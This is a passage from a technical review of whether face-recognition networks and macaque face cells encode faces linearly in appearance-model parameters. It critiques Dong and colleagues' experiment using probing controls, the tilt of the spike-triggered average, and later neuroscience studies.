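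Nor does a good fit show that the network describes faces in terms of the AAM's particular parameters. Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, proved that any invertible remixing of a linear model's parameters predicts the responses equally well, including responses to new stimuli. The example with jaw width and skin lightness shows why. Replace the two parameters with their sum and their difference, and the same activations become

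first activation = 1.5 × sum + 0.5 × difference + 5

second activation = difference + 4

The second unit now looks like a dedicated detector of the difference, although the network has not changed. Gardner and Liu propose reconstructing the stimulus instead of the model's parameters. Drawing the face does this, because without regularisation the decoded face is the same whichever parameters the researcher chose.

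Another difficulty is that a decoder might recover the parameters without a face-recognition network, because 50 numbers determine every pixel of a rendered face. When the shape is fixed, each grey value in the AAM is a constant plus a weighted sum of the appearance parameters. In the model with four pixels, subtracting 110 from the left cheek's grey value gives the appearance parameter exactly. Shape parameters move the features, and their effect on a pixel is close to linear only when the movements are small, as they are among frontal faces. Large turns of the head should be harder to decode from pixels. An early convolutional layer may also do well, since it only computes weighted sums of pixels and sets negative sums to zero.

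### Controls from the literature on probing

Language researchers have dealt with the same problem for years. They call this kind of decoder a probe, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings and successes. Their standard controls also apply to faces.

One baseline is to fit the same regression to the raw input, which for faces means the pixels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for language models by replacing the internal activations with counts of short character sequences from the text. It also randomly compresses the activations to 64 numbers to test how much of a probe's accuracy remains with fewer inputs. Face studies need a similar check because an image has far more pixels than an embedding has units. If the regression predicts the face parameters equally well from the pixels and the embedding, the network has kept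 the parameters, but there is no evidence that it made them easier to decode.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and random weights shows what training contributed. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied this control to a molecule-design network, using 32,054 molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the trained network led by at most 0.036 on any property. The probes had worked because of the architecture and the form of the input. A face network with random weights could produce good reconstructions for the same reason.

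Fitting the map to shuffled pairs gives a baseline score, because matching each set of activations with another image's face vector leaves no relationship to learn. On new images, this map should do no better than predicting the mean face. A higher score would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as including test images in the fit.

Dong and colleagues report none of these three comparisons. Their reconstructions show that the activations retain the face parameters, but not how much of this is due to training for face recognition.

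Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a test of the probe itself. One of their real tasks was to label each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it in all sentences, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer memorised far more, scoring 92.8% on the control, but reached only 97.3% on the real task. Limiting that hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. These results support using linear decoders, although even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

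Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). And it can show that a high score is uninformative. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a non-linear probe for the colour of objects scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on six language models, but the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99.

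*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks bear little resemblance to real language, because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on the control task, and questions whether the control score reflects only the probe, since the activations may carry the information that the task needs.

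That objection is especially strong for faces. The obvious control task would give each person a random face vector and use it for all of that person's photographs. Because face-recognition embeddings are good at telling people apart, a decoder could learn the vector from some of the photographs and return it for the others. A high score would then mostly reflect the quality of the embedding. Testing on people left out of training avoids this problem, because a new person's photograph contains no information about their random vector.

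A more useful control for faces would follow *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's reasoning will lead to success when inserted into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and fitted control probes the same way as the real ones. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their controls. For faces, the control would shuffle face vectors only among photographs with the same head angle and lighting. A decoder fitted to those pairs would learn to draw the average face for each combination of angle and lighting, so the real decoder's advantage over it would measure how much information about the individual the real decoder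 recovers.

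## The experiment on six face-recognition networks

When Dong and colleagues ran their experiment, a popular explanation for the accuracy of face-recognition networks was that they compute complicated, non-linear features of the image. Chang and Tsao's results in monkeys suggested a simpler possibility, that a linear map connects the activations to AAM parameters. Dong and colleagues tested for such a map in the last layers of six networks.

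### The networks and the layers

| Network | Layers before the final classifier | Training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 13 convolutional, 2 fully connected | Classify 2,622 people |
| DeepID | 4 convolutional, 1 fully connected | Classify about 10,000 people |
| ResNet-Face | 29 convolutional, then the embedding | Place photographs of one person close together |
| SphereFace | 20 convolutional, 1 fully connected | Classify people by angle, with a margin that multiplies the angle |
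| Light-CNN | 29 layers | Classify about 79,000 people from grey images |
| ArcFace | 18 convolutional, 1 fully connected | Classify people by angle, with a margin added to the angle |

ResNet-Face, from the Dlib toolkit, is a standard 34-layer image-recognition network with a few layers removed and half as many filters per layer (dlib, 2017). *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* reports that it was trained on about three million photographs of 7,485 people and produces an embedding of 128 numbers. Light-CNN uses greyscale images to reduce the effect of lighting, according to *A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels* (2015).

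SphereFace and ArcFace give each person in the training set a direction in embedding space, and training turns the embeddings of that person's photographs towards it. In *SphereFace* (2017), the margin usually multiplies the angle between a photograph's embedding and its own person's direction by four, so the photograph counts as correctly classified only if that angle is less than a quarter of the angle to anyone else's direction.

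In VGG-Face, Dong and colleagues recorded the activations of the last convolutional layer (layer 13) and the two fully connected layers after it (layers 14 and 15). In the other five networks, they recorded only the embedding layer, which is the last fully connected layer before the classifier.

### Rendered faces from three collections

The photographs came from three standard collections. The researchers used 17,430 studio photographs from Multi-PIE, showing 249 people with neutral expressions, each at 7 head angles and under 10 kinds of lighting. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 uncontrolled photographs of 5,749 people, and its standard test consists of 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person. The researchers also took 50 images each of 40 men and 40 women from MegaFace, a much larger collection of uncontrolled photographs, and made another 6,000 pairs from these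 4,000 images, again with half showing the same person.

In the experiment, the researchers gave the networks only the rendered faces, not these photographs. They preferred rendered faces, which leave out the background, hair and neck, because they regarded these as unrelated to identity.

The networks had learned from photographs, however, so their published accuracies do not apply to rendered faces. *SphereFace* lists accuracies on LFW photographs of 98.95% for VGG-Face and 99.42% for a 64-layer version of SphereFace, which is deeper than the one Dong and colleagues used. *A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels* reports that Light-CNN, without any training on Multi-PIE, identified 99.6% of Multi-PIE photographs with the head turned by 45 degrees. The only network the experiment tested on rendered faces at unfamiliar angles was the older VGG-Face, which did not come near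 that figure.

### Five ways of dividing Multi-PIE

VGG-Face needed further training, or fine-tuning, on some of the rendered faces of the 249 people in Multi-PIE before it could recognise them. Dong and colleagues trained only the final classification layer in one version, VGG-Face1, and every layer in another, VGG-Face2. They divided the images in five ways, and the last two columns give the percentage of test images that each version recognised.

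| Split | Training images | Test images | VGG-Face1 | VGG-Face2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30°, −15°, 0°, 45° | −45°, 15°, 30° | 72.70 | 83.73 |
| 2 | −30°, −15°, 0°, 30°, 45° | −45°, 15° | 75.74 | 88.05 |
| 3 | 6 random kinds of lighting | the other 4 | 99.54 | 99.01 |
| 4 | −45°, 15°, 30° | −30°, −15°, 0°, 45° | 58.78 | 72.33 |
| 5 | 3 random head angles | the other 4 | 61.71 | 81.90 |

New lighting caused almost no errors, but new head angles caused many. On the four splits with new angles, VGG-Face2 scored between 11 and 20 percentage points higher than VGG-Face1, so Dong and colleagues understate the difference when they describe it as close to VGG-Face1 or slightly better. The original layers evidently did not suit turned, rendered faces very well, and training them on such faces helped.

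Every Multi-PIE split divides each person's images between the training set and the test set, so all 249 people appear in both. The results therefore don't show how well the linear map works for people it wasn't fitted to. LFW provides such a test because its standard protocol divides the pairs into ten groups with no people in common. The researchers fitted the map to nine groups and tested it on the tenth, testing on each group in turn. They also used ten groups for MegaFace, but do not say whether the same person could appear in more than one.

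### How well face vectors predicted activations

For each unit, the researchers fitted the encoding equation to the training images, predicted the unit's activations for the test images and correlated the predictions with the real activations. They averaged the correlations over the units in each layer. They computed the Pearson coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient, which compares only their rank order. The two coefficients gave similar results.

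On Multi-PIE, the average was around 0.6 at layer 14 of VGG-Face and close to 0.4 at layer 15. The averages for VGG-Face2 were much the same, although it recognised people far better. A network can therefore become much more accurate without its activations becoming easier to predict from the face parameters.

On LFW and MegaFace, where the researchers used all six networks without fine-tuning, most averages were above 0.4. The averages for ResNet-Face, SphereFace, Light-CNN and ArcFace were close to 0.6 or higher. Dong and colleagues conclude that the linear model tends to fit newer networks better. Six networks are too few to determine why, because the newer ones also differ from VGG-Face and DeepID in architecture, training data and training objective.

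Most of the unexplained variation must have a source other than the step that sets negative sums to zero, which follows every layer of VGG-Face, including the fully connected ones. That step can make a unit harder to predict linearly. Suppose that a unit's sum follows the face parameters perfectly and has a bell-shaped distribution, but is positive for only one face in six. After the negative sums become zero, the correlation with the best linear prediction is only about 0.61. Passing the prediction through a cubic curve would then raise the correlation to about 0.97, but the cubic curve that Dong and colleagues tried made no difference.

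A correlation of 0.6 leaves at least 64% of a unit's variance unexplained, and a correlation of 0.4 leaves at least 84%. The researchers also report that more than 94% of the correlations in each network were statistically significant at the 0.01 level. Significance is easy to reach with so many images. One LFW group has up to 1,200, enough to make a correlation of 0.08 significant. The correlations are moderate in strength, and the significance tests establish only that the relation is not a coincidence.

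### The reconstructions

Dong and colleagues show reconstructions of one example face from Multi-PIE and one from MegaFace. The Multi-PIE face appears six times, reconstructed from each of the three layers in both versions of VGG-Face. The MegaFace face also appears six times, once for each network. The researchers call all twelve reconstructions "similar to the original synthesized face image", meaning the rendered face. The faces they decoded with Chang and Tsao's axis model looked dramatically different from the original.

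The paper describes the appearance data as grey values, but it also explains that the reconstruction from Light-CNN is grey because that network takes grey input. The other reconstructions were therefore presumably in colour, so the appearance parameters must have described colour as well.

The published evidence for the reconstructions consists of these twelve pictures of two people. Dong and colleagues do not report the error of the decoded parameters, their correlation with the true values, or any measure of how similar the pictures are, so readers cannot tell how typical the two examples were. The Multi-PIE decoder had also been trained on other images of the same person. Dong and colleagues show no reconstructions for LFW, the only collection on which the method is known to have been tested with held-out identities.

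### Recognising people from predicted activations

The researchers found further support for the linear model by testing whether its predicted activations could replace the real ones in recognising people. For Multi-PIE, they trained linear classifiers on the predicted activations, using two common training objectives. The classifiers came close to both versions of VGG-Face or beat them when trained on predictions for layers 14 and 15, and came close in most cases when trained on predictions for layer 13.

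For LFW and MegaFace, Dong and colleagues compared the two faces in each pair by the distance between their predicted activations. They measured accuracy at a threshold chosen on the training pairs and the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches are as frequent as missed ones. On both measures, the predicted activations scored close to the real ones for all six networks. They concluded that a linear model can rival state-of-the-art networks at face recognition.

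The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the network does not process the test image on the linear model's side. The prediction starts from the image's face vector p, which the researchers already know:

r̂ = Tp + b

A linear classifier gives each person a list of weights θ and computes a score from them:

score = θᵀr̂ = (Tᵀθ)ᵀp + θᵀb

The term θᵀb is a constant, and the rest is a weighted sum of the 50 face parameters with the weights Tᵀθ. A linear classifier on the predicted activations is therefore a linear classifier on the face parameters. In the earlier example with two units, suppose that a classifier adds the first activation to twice the second. Its score is

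(2 × width + lightness + 5) + 2 × (width − lightness + 4) = 4 × width − lightness + 13

and the classifier could have computed this from the width and lightness without knowing that a network exists. It works in the other direction too. If the 50 columns of T are linearly independent, some choice of θ reproduces any set of weights on the parameters.

The network does have a minor influence on the classifiers. Dong and colleagues penalised large values of θ during training, and the smallest penalty for a given set of parameter weights w is proportional to

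wᵀ(TᵀT)⁻¹w

This makes it easier to rely on parameters that change the activations a lot than on the others. Otherwise, a classifier trained directly on the 50 numbers should have done about as well, but the researchers do not report one.

The recognition result shows that the 50 face parameters carry enough information for a linear classifier to tell 249 known people apart about as well as VGG-Face can from the rendered images. VGG-Face had no extra information to use, because the same 50 numbers determine every rendered image. On photographs, a network could also use hair, moles and other details that the AAM leaves out, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a linear classifier on 50 numbers to perform as well there.

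The linear model's predictions sometimes beat the network they imitate, and either of two differences could explain this. VGG-Face1 is itself a linear classifier on the real activations of layer 15, since only its last layer was trained on the rendered faces. Those activations include everything that the linear model fails to predict. If part of this changes with head angle, a classifier trained on only three or four angles can come to depend on patterns that disappear at the others. VGG-Face1 also has to fit thousands of weights per person, whereas a classifier on the face parameters effectively has 50. Neither explanation would mean that the linear model represents faces better than the network in general.

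### Verification as a weighted distance

The same algebra applies to verification, but there the network matters more. The constant b cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another, so the squared distance between two faces p₁ and p₂ is

‖r̂₁ − r̂₂‖² = (p₁ − p₂)ᵀ TᵀT (p₁ − p₂)

This is a distance between the face vectors themselves in which the matrix TᵀT sets the weights. In the two-unit example it equals

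5 × (difference in width)² + 2 × (difference in width) × (difference in lightness) + 2 × (difference in lightness)²

The squared distance between two faces is 5 if they differ only by one unit of width, and 2 if they differ only by one unit of lightness. A network that mostly responds little to lighting would give little weight to the parameters that lighting changes, so those parameters would have little effect on the predicted activations. The weights come from the network's responses, not from identity labels in the new collection, so good verification could show that the network gives more weight to the parameters that distinguish people.

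To establish that, the researchers would have needed to compare the weighted distance with a plain distance between face vectors, in which every parameter counts equally. Without this baseline, nobody can tell how much of the accuracy came from the network's weights and how much from the 50 numbers themselves.

The distance measure may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues measured straight-line distance between activations, but the designers of SphereFace and Light-CNN compare embeddings by angle, and ArcFace's training also separates people by angle. The two measures rank pairs in the same order if all embeddings have the same length, but the researchers do not mention scaling them. Suppose that two photographs of one person produce the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), and a photograph of someone else produces (0, 1). The first two point in the same direction, so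 comparing angles correctly matches them. By straight-line distance, however, they are 2 apart, while (1, 0) is only 1.41 from the other person's embedding. If this made the real activations less accurate at recognizing people, it would have been easier for the predicted activations to come close to their accuracy.

### What Dong and colleagues concluded

The researchers conclude that face-recognition networks "could be considered as a linear model in a 50-D parameter space". They take this to be an inherent property of face-recognition networks in general, because the six networks have such different architectures. They also think the results support the theory that networks recognise objects by recovering the parameters of the process that generated the image, and they suggest training simpler networks to predict such parameters directly. They consider the networks similar to monkey face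 cells at a coarse level but different in detail, because the axis model did not fit the networks.

The correlations support the weaker claim that the activations have a substantial linear component. The model does not fully describe the layer, because it leaves well over half the variance of a typical unit unexplained. The agreement between six architectures is good evidence that the linear component does not depend on one particular design. It does not show that face recognition produces the component, because all six networks were trained on that task and were given images generated by the same AAM.

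Dong and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their study. They studied only faces, which all have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, and they doubt that a simple linear model would extend to objects as varied as tables and cars. They used only one face model, and others would define different parameters. They also did not test adversarial images, which contain small changes that people hardly notice but can make a network give the wrong answer.

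### Later tests of the linear relation

Later researchers tested parts of the result with other networks and face models. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, trained a seven-layer network to recognise people and showed it faces from an AAM with the same 25 shape and 25 appearance parameters. They too decoded face vectors from its activations. When they mixed frontal and profile faces, they could decode both views with similar accuracy only from the top layer.

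In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported a measured decoding error and a comparison with pixels, both of which the 2019 experiment lacked. They trained five networks of the same basic design on about three million images rendered from a three-dimensional face model. Three networks learned to separate or classify people, and one of these also learned to classify other properties such as age and lighting. The other two were autoencoders, which learn to redraw a face from a short list of numbers. The researchers then used linear decoders to predict the positions of points on the surface of the face from each network's embedding.

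The error was largest for the network that had learned only to place images of the same person close together. It was smaller for the two classifiers and smallest for the autoencoders. A principal component analysis of the pixels, with 512 components and no network, did about as well as the autoencoders. On those images, learning to recognise people did not make the shape of a face easier to read out linearly than it was from the pixels. This does not prove that pixels would have matched the six networks in the earlier experiment, because the face model and the networks were different, but it makes the lack of a pixel comparison there an important omission.

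Recognition training is not necessary for the linear relation either. In *Replicating neuroscience observations on ML/MF and AM face patches*, Han, Xing and colleagues reproduced the relation to AAM parameters in a network that generates images instead of recognising people. The resemblance to the brain has also turned out to be looser than Dong and colleagues hoped. In *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021) found that face-identification networks explained the responses of monkey face cells poorly, partly because the networks' units react less to lighting.

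The claim that the property is general has better support. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fitted linear maps from one network's embeddings to another's on 70% of the people in a collection and tested them on the remaining 30%. In LFW, searching the embeddings of AdaFace, another face-recognition network, with an ArcFace embedding found the right person 0.2% of the time before alignment and 99.6% of the time after a rotation. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) had also found linear correspondences between face networks.

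If a linear map converts the embedding e₁ of one network into the embedding e₂ of another, and a second linear map decodes face parameters from e₂, the two together decode them from e₁:

e₂ ≈ We₁ + d and p̂ = De₂ + c give p̂ ≈ DWe₁ + (Dd + c)

Linear decoding would therefore carry over between networks, with some loss at each approximation. Rubab and colleagues mainly checked whether the aligned embeddings match the right people, so their maps could still lose head angle or lighting, which hardly affect that test but account for much of how a reconstructed image looks. Alignment also worked between two general-purpose image models never trained on face recognition, raising accuracy on LFW from 0.2% to 87%, so part of what the networks have in common seems to come from the faces themselves.

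## Why a single-axis model fitted monkey face cells but not the networks

Dong and colleagues took the axis model from the monkey experiments, where it had predicted the responses of face cells well. It failed on all six networks, and they concluded that networks and monkey brains differ in the details of how they represent faces. A more likely reason for the failure is that the two studies chose the axis differently.

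### Reading faces from 205 cells

Chang and Tsao used brain scans of two macaques to locate face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. They recorded from 106 cells in the middle patches and 99 in an anterior patch called AM, which seems to be the last stage of face processing in that part of the brain. While each cell was recorded, the monkey saw the whole set of 2,000 rendered faces three to five times. Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for the same time. Chang and Tsao counted each cell's spikes, or electrical pulses, between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared.

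To reconstruct each face, the researchers fitted the decoder to all the other faces, none of which showed the same "person". Cells in AM gave better estimates of the appearance parameters and cells in the middle patches gave better estimates of the shape parameters, so the reconstructions were closest to the original faces when the researchers used both.

To score the decoder, the researchers picked 40 faces at random, decoded one of them and checked which of the 40 true face vectors was closest to the result. The closest vector belonged to the decoded face about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They also asked 78 people online which of two faces looked more like a reconstruction, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. People chose correctly 88.3% of the time when the wrong face was random, and 69.6% of the time when it was the closest match to the reconstruction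 among 39 random faces.

Recording the cells one after another and combining the responses afterwards may have helped the decoder. Chance fluctuations were then probably independent from cell to cell, and so easier to average out than the shared fluctuations of cells that fire at the same time.

### One axis per cell

The decoder needs only a roughly linear relation between the responses and the parameters. The axis model is a more specific proposal about each cell:

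response = f(w · p)

Here p is the face vector, w is the cell's axis, and w · p is the sum of the 50 parameters, each multiplied by its weight in w. The function f is a curve, in this case a cubic polynomial. A cell with a weight of 2 for jaw width and 1 for skin lightness responds equally to faces at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 4). These faces look quite different, but 2 × width + lightness is 2 for all three.

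In the rival exemplar model, each cell has one preferred face, and its response depends on the distance from that face. A cell that preferred (1, 0) would respond less to (0, 2), at a distance of 2.2, and less still to (−1, 4), at a distance of 4.5. Such a cell could detect one particular person. Some cells in AM had seemed to work this way because they responded to only a few people, whichever way the head was turned.

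Chang and Tsao fitted the axis model and the exemplar model to 32 cells by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's settings step by step to reduce prediction error. Each model had 54 settings, 50 for the axis or the preferred face and 4 for the curve. They fitted the models on 1,900 faces and tested them on the other 100, which they had shown ten times as often to get more reliable averages. The axis model explained 56.9% of the variance in the responses, and the exemplar model explained 41.7%.

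No model could have explained 100% of the variance, because a cell fires a different number of spikes each time the same face appears. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling by using half of the trials to predict the other half, and got about 71%. The axis model therefore explained about 80% of the variance that any model could have explained. Its fit also depended on the face space. With 50 eigenfaces instead of the AAM parameters, it explained only about 30% of the variance.

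If a cell has a single axis, changing a face in a direction perpendicular to that axis should not change the cell's response. To test this, the researchers estimated each cell's axis by its spike-triggered average (STA), the average of the face vectors weighted by the number of spikes each face produced. They calculated the STA while still recording from the cell, then recorded its responses to 144 new faces from a grid, with the STA as one direction and the longest direction perpendicular to it as the other. Across 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5% as much in the perpendicular direction as along the STA.

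In the main set of 2,000 faces, the apparent detectors also responded strongly only to faces far along one axis. Those faces could differ greatly in other ways, which explains why such a cell sometimes responds to several people who look nothing alike.

Chang and Tsao also used simulations to explore why a brain would use axes. They trained a simple network to identify 200 faces from the responses of ten units. Once the face space had more than three dimensions, the network made fewer errors with axis units than with exemplar units. With 200 units, it made about as many errors with either kind above six dimensions, but axis units were better when the responses were very noisy. These advantages would apply to artificial networks too.

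### Two tests on networks

Chang and Tsao tested this on a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained to recognise 500 rendered people, each at nine head angles and nine positions in the image. Each of the 500 units in the last layer produced the score for one person. The axis model explained 80.0% of the variance in their activations, compared with 67.5% for the exemplar model, even though it would have been natural for each unit to prefer the face of the person it scored.

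The results of Dong and colleagues look like the opposite:

| | Chang and Tsao, small network | Dong and colleagues, six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | Fitted together with the curve | Fixed at the STA |
| Settings fitted per unit | 54 | 4 |
| Faces | Frontal | Varied head angles and lighting |
| Scale of the parameters | Equal total variance for shape and appearance | Not reported |
| Fit | 80.0% of variance (a correlation of about 0.89) | Correlations mostly around 0.25 or lower (about 6% of variance) |

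The linear model had reached correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on the same images. On Multi-PIE, classifiers trained on the axis model's predictions were also much less accurate than VGG-Face at telling people apart in most cases. On the other two collections, face verification was less accurate with the predictions than with the real activations.

### How the spike-triggered average tilts

Fixing the axis at the STA probably explains most of the gap. This is an inference from the formulas in the two papers, neither of which discusses it. For a unit with activation rᵢ to the face pᵢ, the STA is

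STA = Σ rᵢpᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Suppose the unit is perfectly linear, so that r = w · p + b, and that each parameter averages zero over the faces. The constant b then drops out of the top line, which leaves

STA = Cw / r̄

where C is the covariance matrix of the parameters and r̄ is the unit's average activation. Dividing by r̄ does not matter, because the fitted curve can compensate for it. Multiplying by C does matter. If the parameters are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, Cw points in the same direction as w. Otherwise it generally tilts towards the parameters that vary most.

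Take two uncorrelated parameters with variances of 100 and 1, and a unit that follows

activation = 0.1 × first + second

Both parameters matter equally to this unit, since each contributes 1 to its variance of 2. But the STA points along (100 × 0.1, 1 × 1), or (10, 1), so the axis model has to predict the activation from

projection = 10 × first + second

The first parameter accounts for 10,000 of the projection's variance of 10,001, and the second has almost disappeared. The covariance between the activation and the projection is 0.1 × 10 × 100 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 101, so their correlation is

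101 / √(2 × 10,001) ≈ 0.71

The unit is perfectly linear, yet the axis model explains only about half of its variance. If the parameters are normally distributed, applying a cubic function to the projection does not increase the explained variance.

With more parameters, the correlation can fall much further. Suppose that one parameter has a variance of 100, the other 49 have a variance of 1, and all 50 contribute equally to the activation. The correlation is then only 0.21. Real units are also not perfectly linear, which reduces the axis model's fit even more. If the best linear prediction correlates 0.6 with a unit's activation, and the STA projection correlates 0.42 with that prediction, the axis model's correlation with the activation is 0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.25.

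The tilt could also explain why the reconstructions looked so unlike the originals. Dong and colleagues do not describe how they decoded faces with the axis model, but if they solved the fitted equations for the face, the tilt would have distorted the result. We can show this by adding a second unit with weights of 0.1 and −1, whose STA points along (10, −1). For each unit, the best straight-line fit multiplies the projection by 101 / 10,001, or about 0.0101. Solving the two equations together returns the first parameter almost unchanged, but makes the second about 99 times its true value.

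The difference between the variances depends partly on the units of measurement. Suppose a warped face has 10,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 37 grey levels, and each of the 136 landmark coordinates has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The total variance is then about 13.7 million for appearance and 3,400 for shape, so the STAs would mostly reflect appearance. If the grey values ran from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255, the total for appearance would be only about 210, and the STAs would be weighted towards shape, even though the faces and the network were the same. Linear regression gives the same predictions either way, because its weights adjust to the units.

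The monkey study avoided this problem by scaling shape and appearance equally. Chang and Tsao needed equal scaling because they used the STA to measure whether a cell depended more on shape or on appearance, a method that Raman and Hosoya later applied to network units. But Chang and Tsao did not give each of the 50 parameters the same variance, so their STAs were probably biased somewhat towards the leading components.

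The grid experiment suggests that this tilt was small. For the two-parameter unit above, faces spread over the usual range in each direction would change the activation about 70% as much at right angles to the STA as along it. In the monkey cells, the change at right angles was 8.5% of the change along the STA. The responses to the 2,000 random faces are less informative about the tilt, because a linear cell's responses to such faces show no slope at right angles to its STA, however tilted the STA is.

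### What a fitted axis would do

Fitting the axis instead of fixing it removes the problem of the tilt. If the curve is a straight line, a unit's axis model is the same as its row of the encoding equation, so the fitted axis model includes the linear model as a special case and can always fit the training images at least as well.

Dong and colleagues nearly ran this test. They added a cubic curve to the linear model, which in effect turned it into an axis model with an axis found by regression, and the curve made no difference to the fit. A single axis per unit therefore fits the six networks about as well as the linear model does. Their finding that the axis model fails applies only to the version that uses the STA as its axis.

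The researchers suggest that the linear model probably did better because it has many more fitted parameters, 51 per unit against the axis model's 4. But the axis model that succeeded in monkeys had 54, so axis models do not inherently have few parameters. The STA also consists of 50 numbers calculated from the training images, but they do not minimise the prediction error.

There may still be a real difference between the networks and the cells. Even a correlation of 0.6 is far below the roughly 0.89 in Chang and Tsao's small network, and noise cannot explain the gap because network activations contain none. The faces may explain part of it. Chang and Tsao trained their network on faces similar to the frontal, AAM-drawn ones they tested it on, whereas the six networks had learned from photographs.

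Head angle is a particular problem for a single axis. Chang and Tsao added profile faces for 46 of the AM cells and found that one set of 51 numbers per cell worked for both views, but their linked face models gave a person the same face vector from the front and from the side. In the network study, a person's face vector changes as the head turns. Refitting the six networks by regression, separately on frontal and turned faces, would show how much of the shortfall comes from head angle.

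Even if cells and network units both have axes, those axes may differ. Chang and Tsao predicted the responses of face cells from weighted sums of 52 units in their small network, but this explained only about 30% of the variance, roughly half as much as the AAM parameters did.

### Doubts about the monkey result

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, dispute that the monkey experiments explain how primates recognise individuals. They object that Chang and Tsao never specified what result would have counted against their account. They ask whether face cells would respond any differently if someone built a similar 50-dimensional space from pictures of round fruit. The poor result with eigenfaces partly answers this, because it shows that using 50 dimensions does not guarantee a good fit. But eigenfaces also come from pictures of faces,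 so the result does not settle the question about fruit.

Rossion and Taubert also doubt that monkeys use the cells to recognise individuals. Monkeys need hundreds of training trials to tell the faces of individual monkeys apart. Turning faces upside down, which badly impairs recognition in people, does not seem to impair it in monkeys. Most recorded face cells lie in a groove called the superior temporal sulcus. Destroying it on both sides of the brain has only a small effect on a monkey's recognition of individual faces, but severely impairs its ability to judge where another animal is looking. They compare decoding faces from these cells to decoding spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, which is probably possible but would not explain how people understand language.

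Some evidence suggests that the result extends to people. Cao and colleagues (2025) cite brain-scanning studies that found axis-based coding of faces in humans. However, these scans combine the activity of many neurons, so they cannot show that single cells have axes. They also do not answer the objection about what the cells are for. That objection affects the comparison with networks too, because a face-recognition system uses its embedding to identify people. If monkey face cells have other functions as well, they would be more likely to respond to gaze, lighting and expression.

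A further weakness of the 2017 study is that it used only faces generated by an AAM, which may have favoured a model based on AAM parameters. Chang and colleagues tested this in 2021 by recording the responses of 159 AM cells to 2,100 photographs of real faces. The AAM explained the responses better than every other model they tried except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces. It matched CORnet-Z on some sets of photographs and beat it on others. The AAM's success in monkeys was therefore not just a product of the rendered faces.

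In the same study, face-recognition networks fit the monkey cells poorly. This is better evidence that networks and brains differ than the axis model's failure on the networks, because it does not depend on the STA. It suggests that the cells and the networks respond to different features of a face, even if both respond along axes.

### An axis that changes during the response

Newer recordings show that a face cell's axis is not fixed. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024), monkeys saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces and 36 familiar ones. At first, the cells in AM had the same axes for both. About 105 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axes for familiar faces began to diverge from those for unfamiliar ones. A decoder fitted to late responses to unfamiliar faces did poorly on familiar faces.

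A larger change happens even with unfamiliar faces. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each image by 60 numbers from AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and fitted each cell's axes separately for every 20 milliseconds of the response. They used regression, which multiplies the STA by the inverse of the covariance matrix and so removes its tilt. In the example with two parameters, this would turn (10, 1) back into (0.1, 1).

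Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's axis for faces roughly matched its axis for objects, and both pointed towards the features that distinguish faces from other things. At about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In the two leading dimensions, the axis for faces reversed in 62% of the cells in a middle patch and 57% of those in AM, where the reversal happened slightly later. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting faces to identifying them. When they fitted a decoder to either the early or the late responses and applied it to the other, the reconstructions failed completely.

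The spike counts in the 2017 study covered 50 to 300 milliseconds, so they combined the responses from before and after the switch. A single axis can fit such a total very well even if the cell never had that axis. For example, if a cell's early response equals the first parameter and its late response equals the second parameter minus the first, the total is the second parameter alone, which a single axis fits perfectly.

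A good linear fit does not require pictures of faces, as Rossion and Taubert suspected. In one recorded cell, one axis explained 62% of the variance in responses to objects, and a different axis explained 54% of the variance in responses to faces. But across the cells, the axes fitted to objects could not predict the responses to faces, so the cells encoded faces differently from objects.

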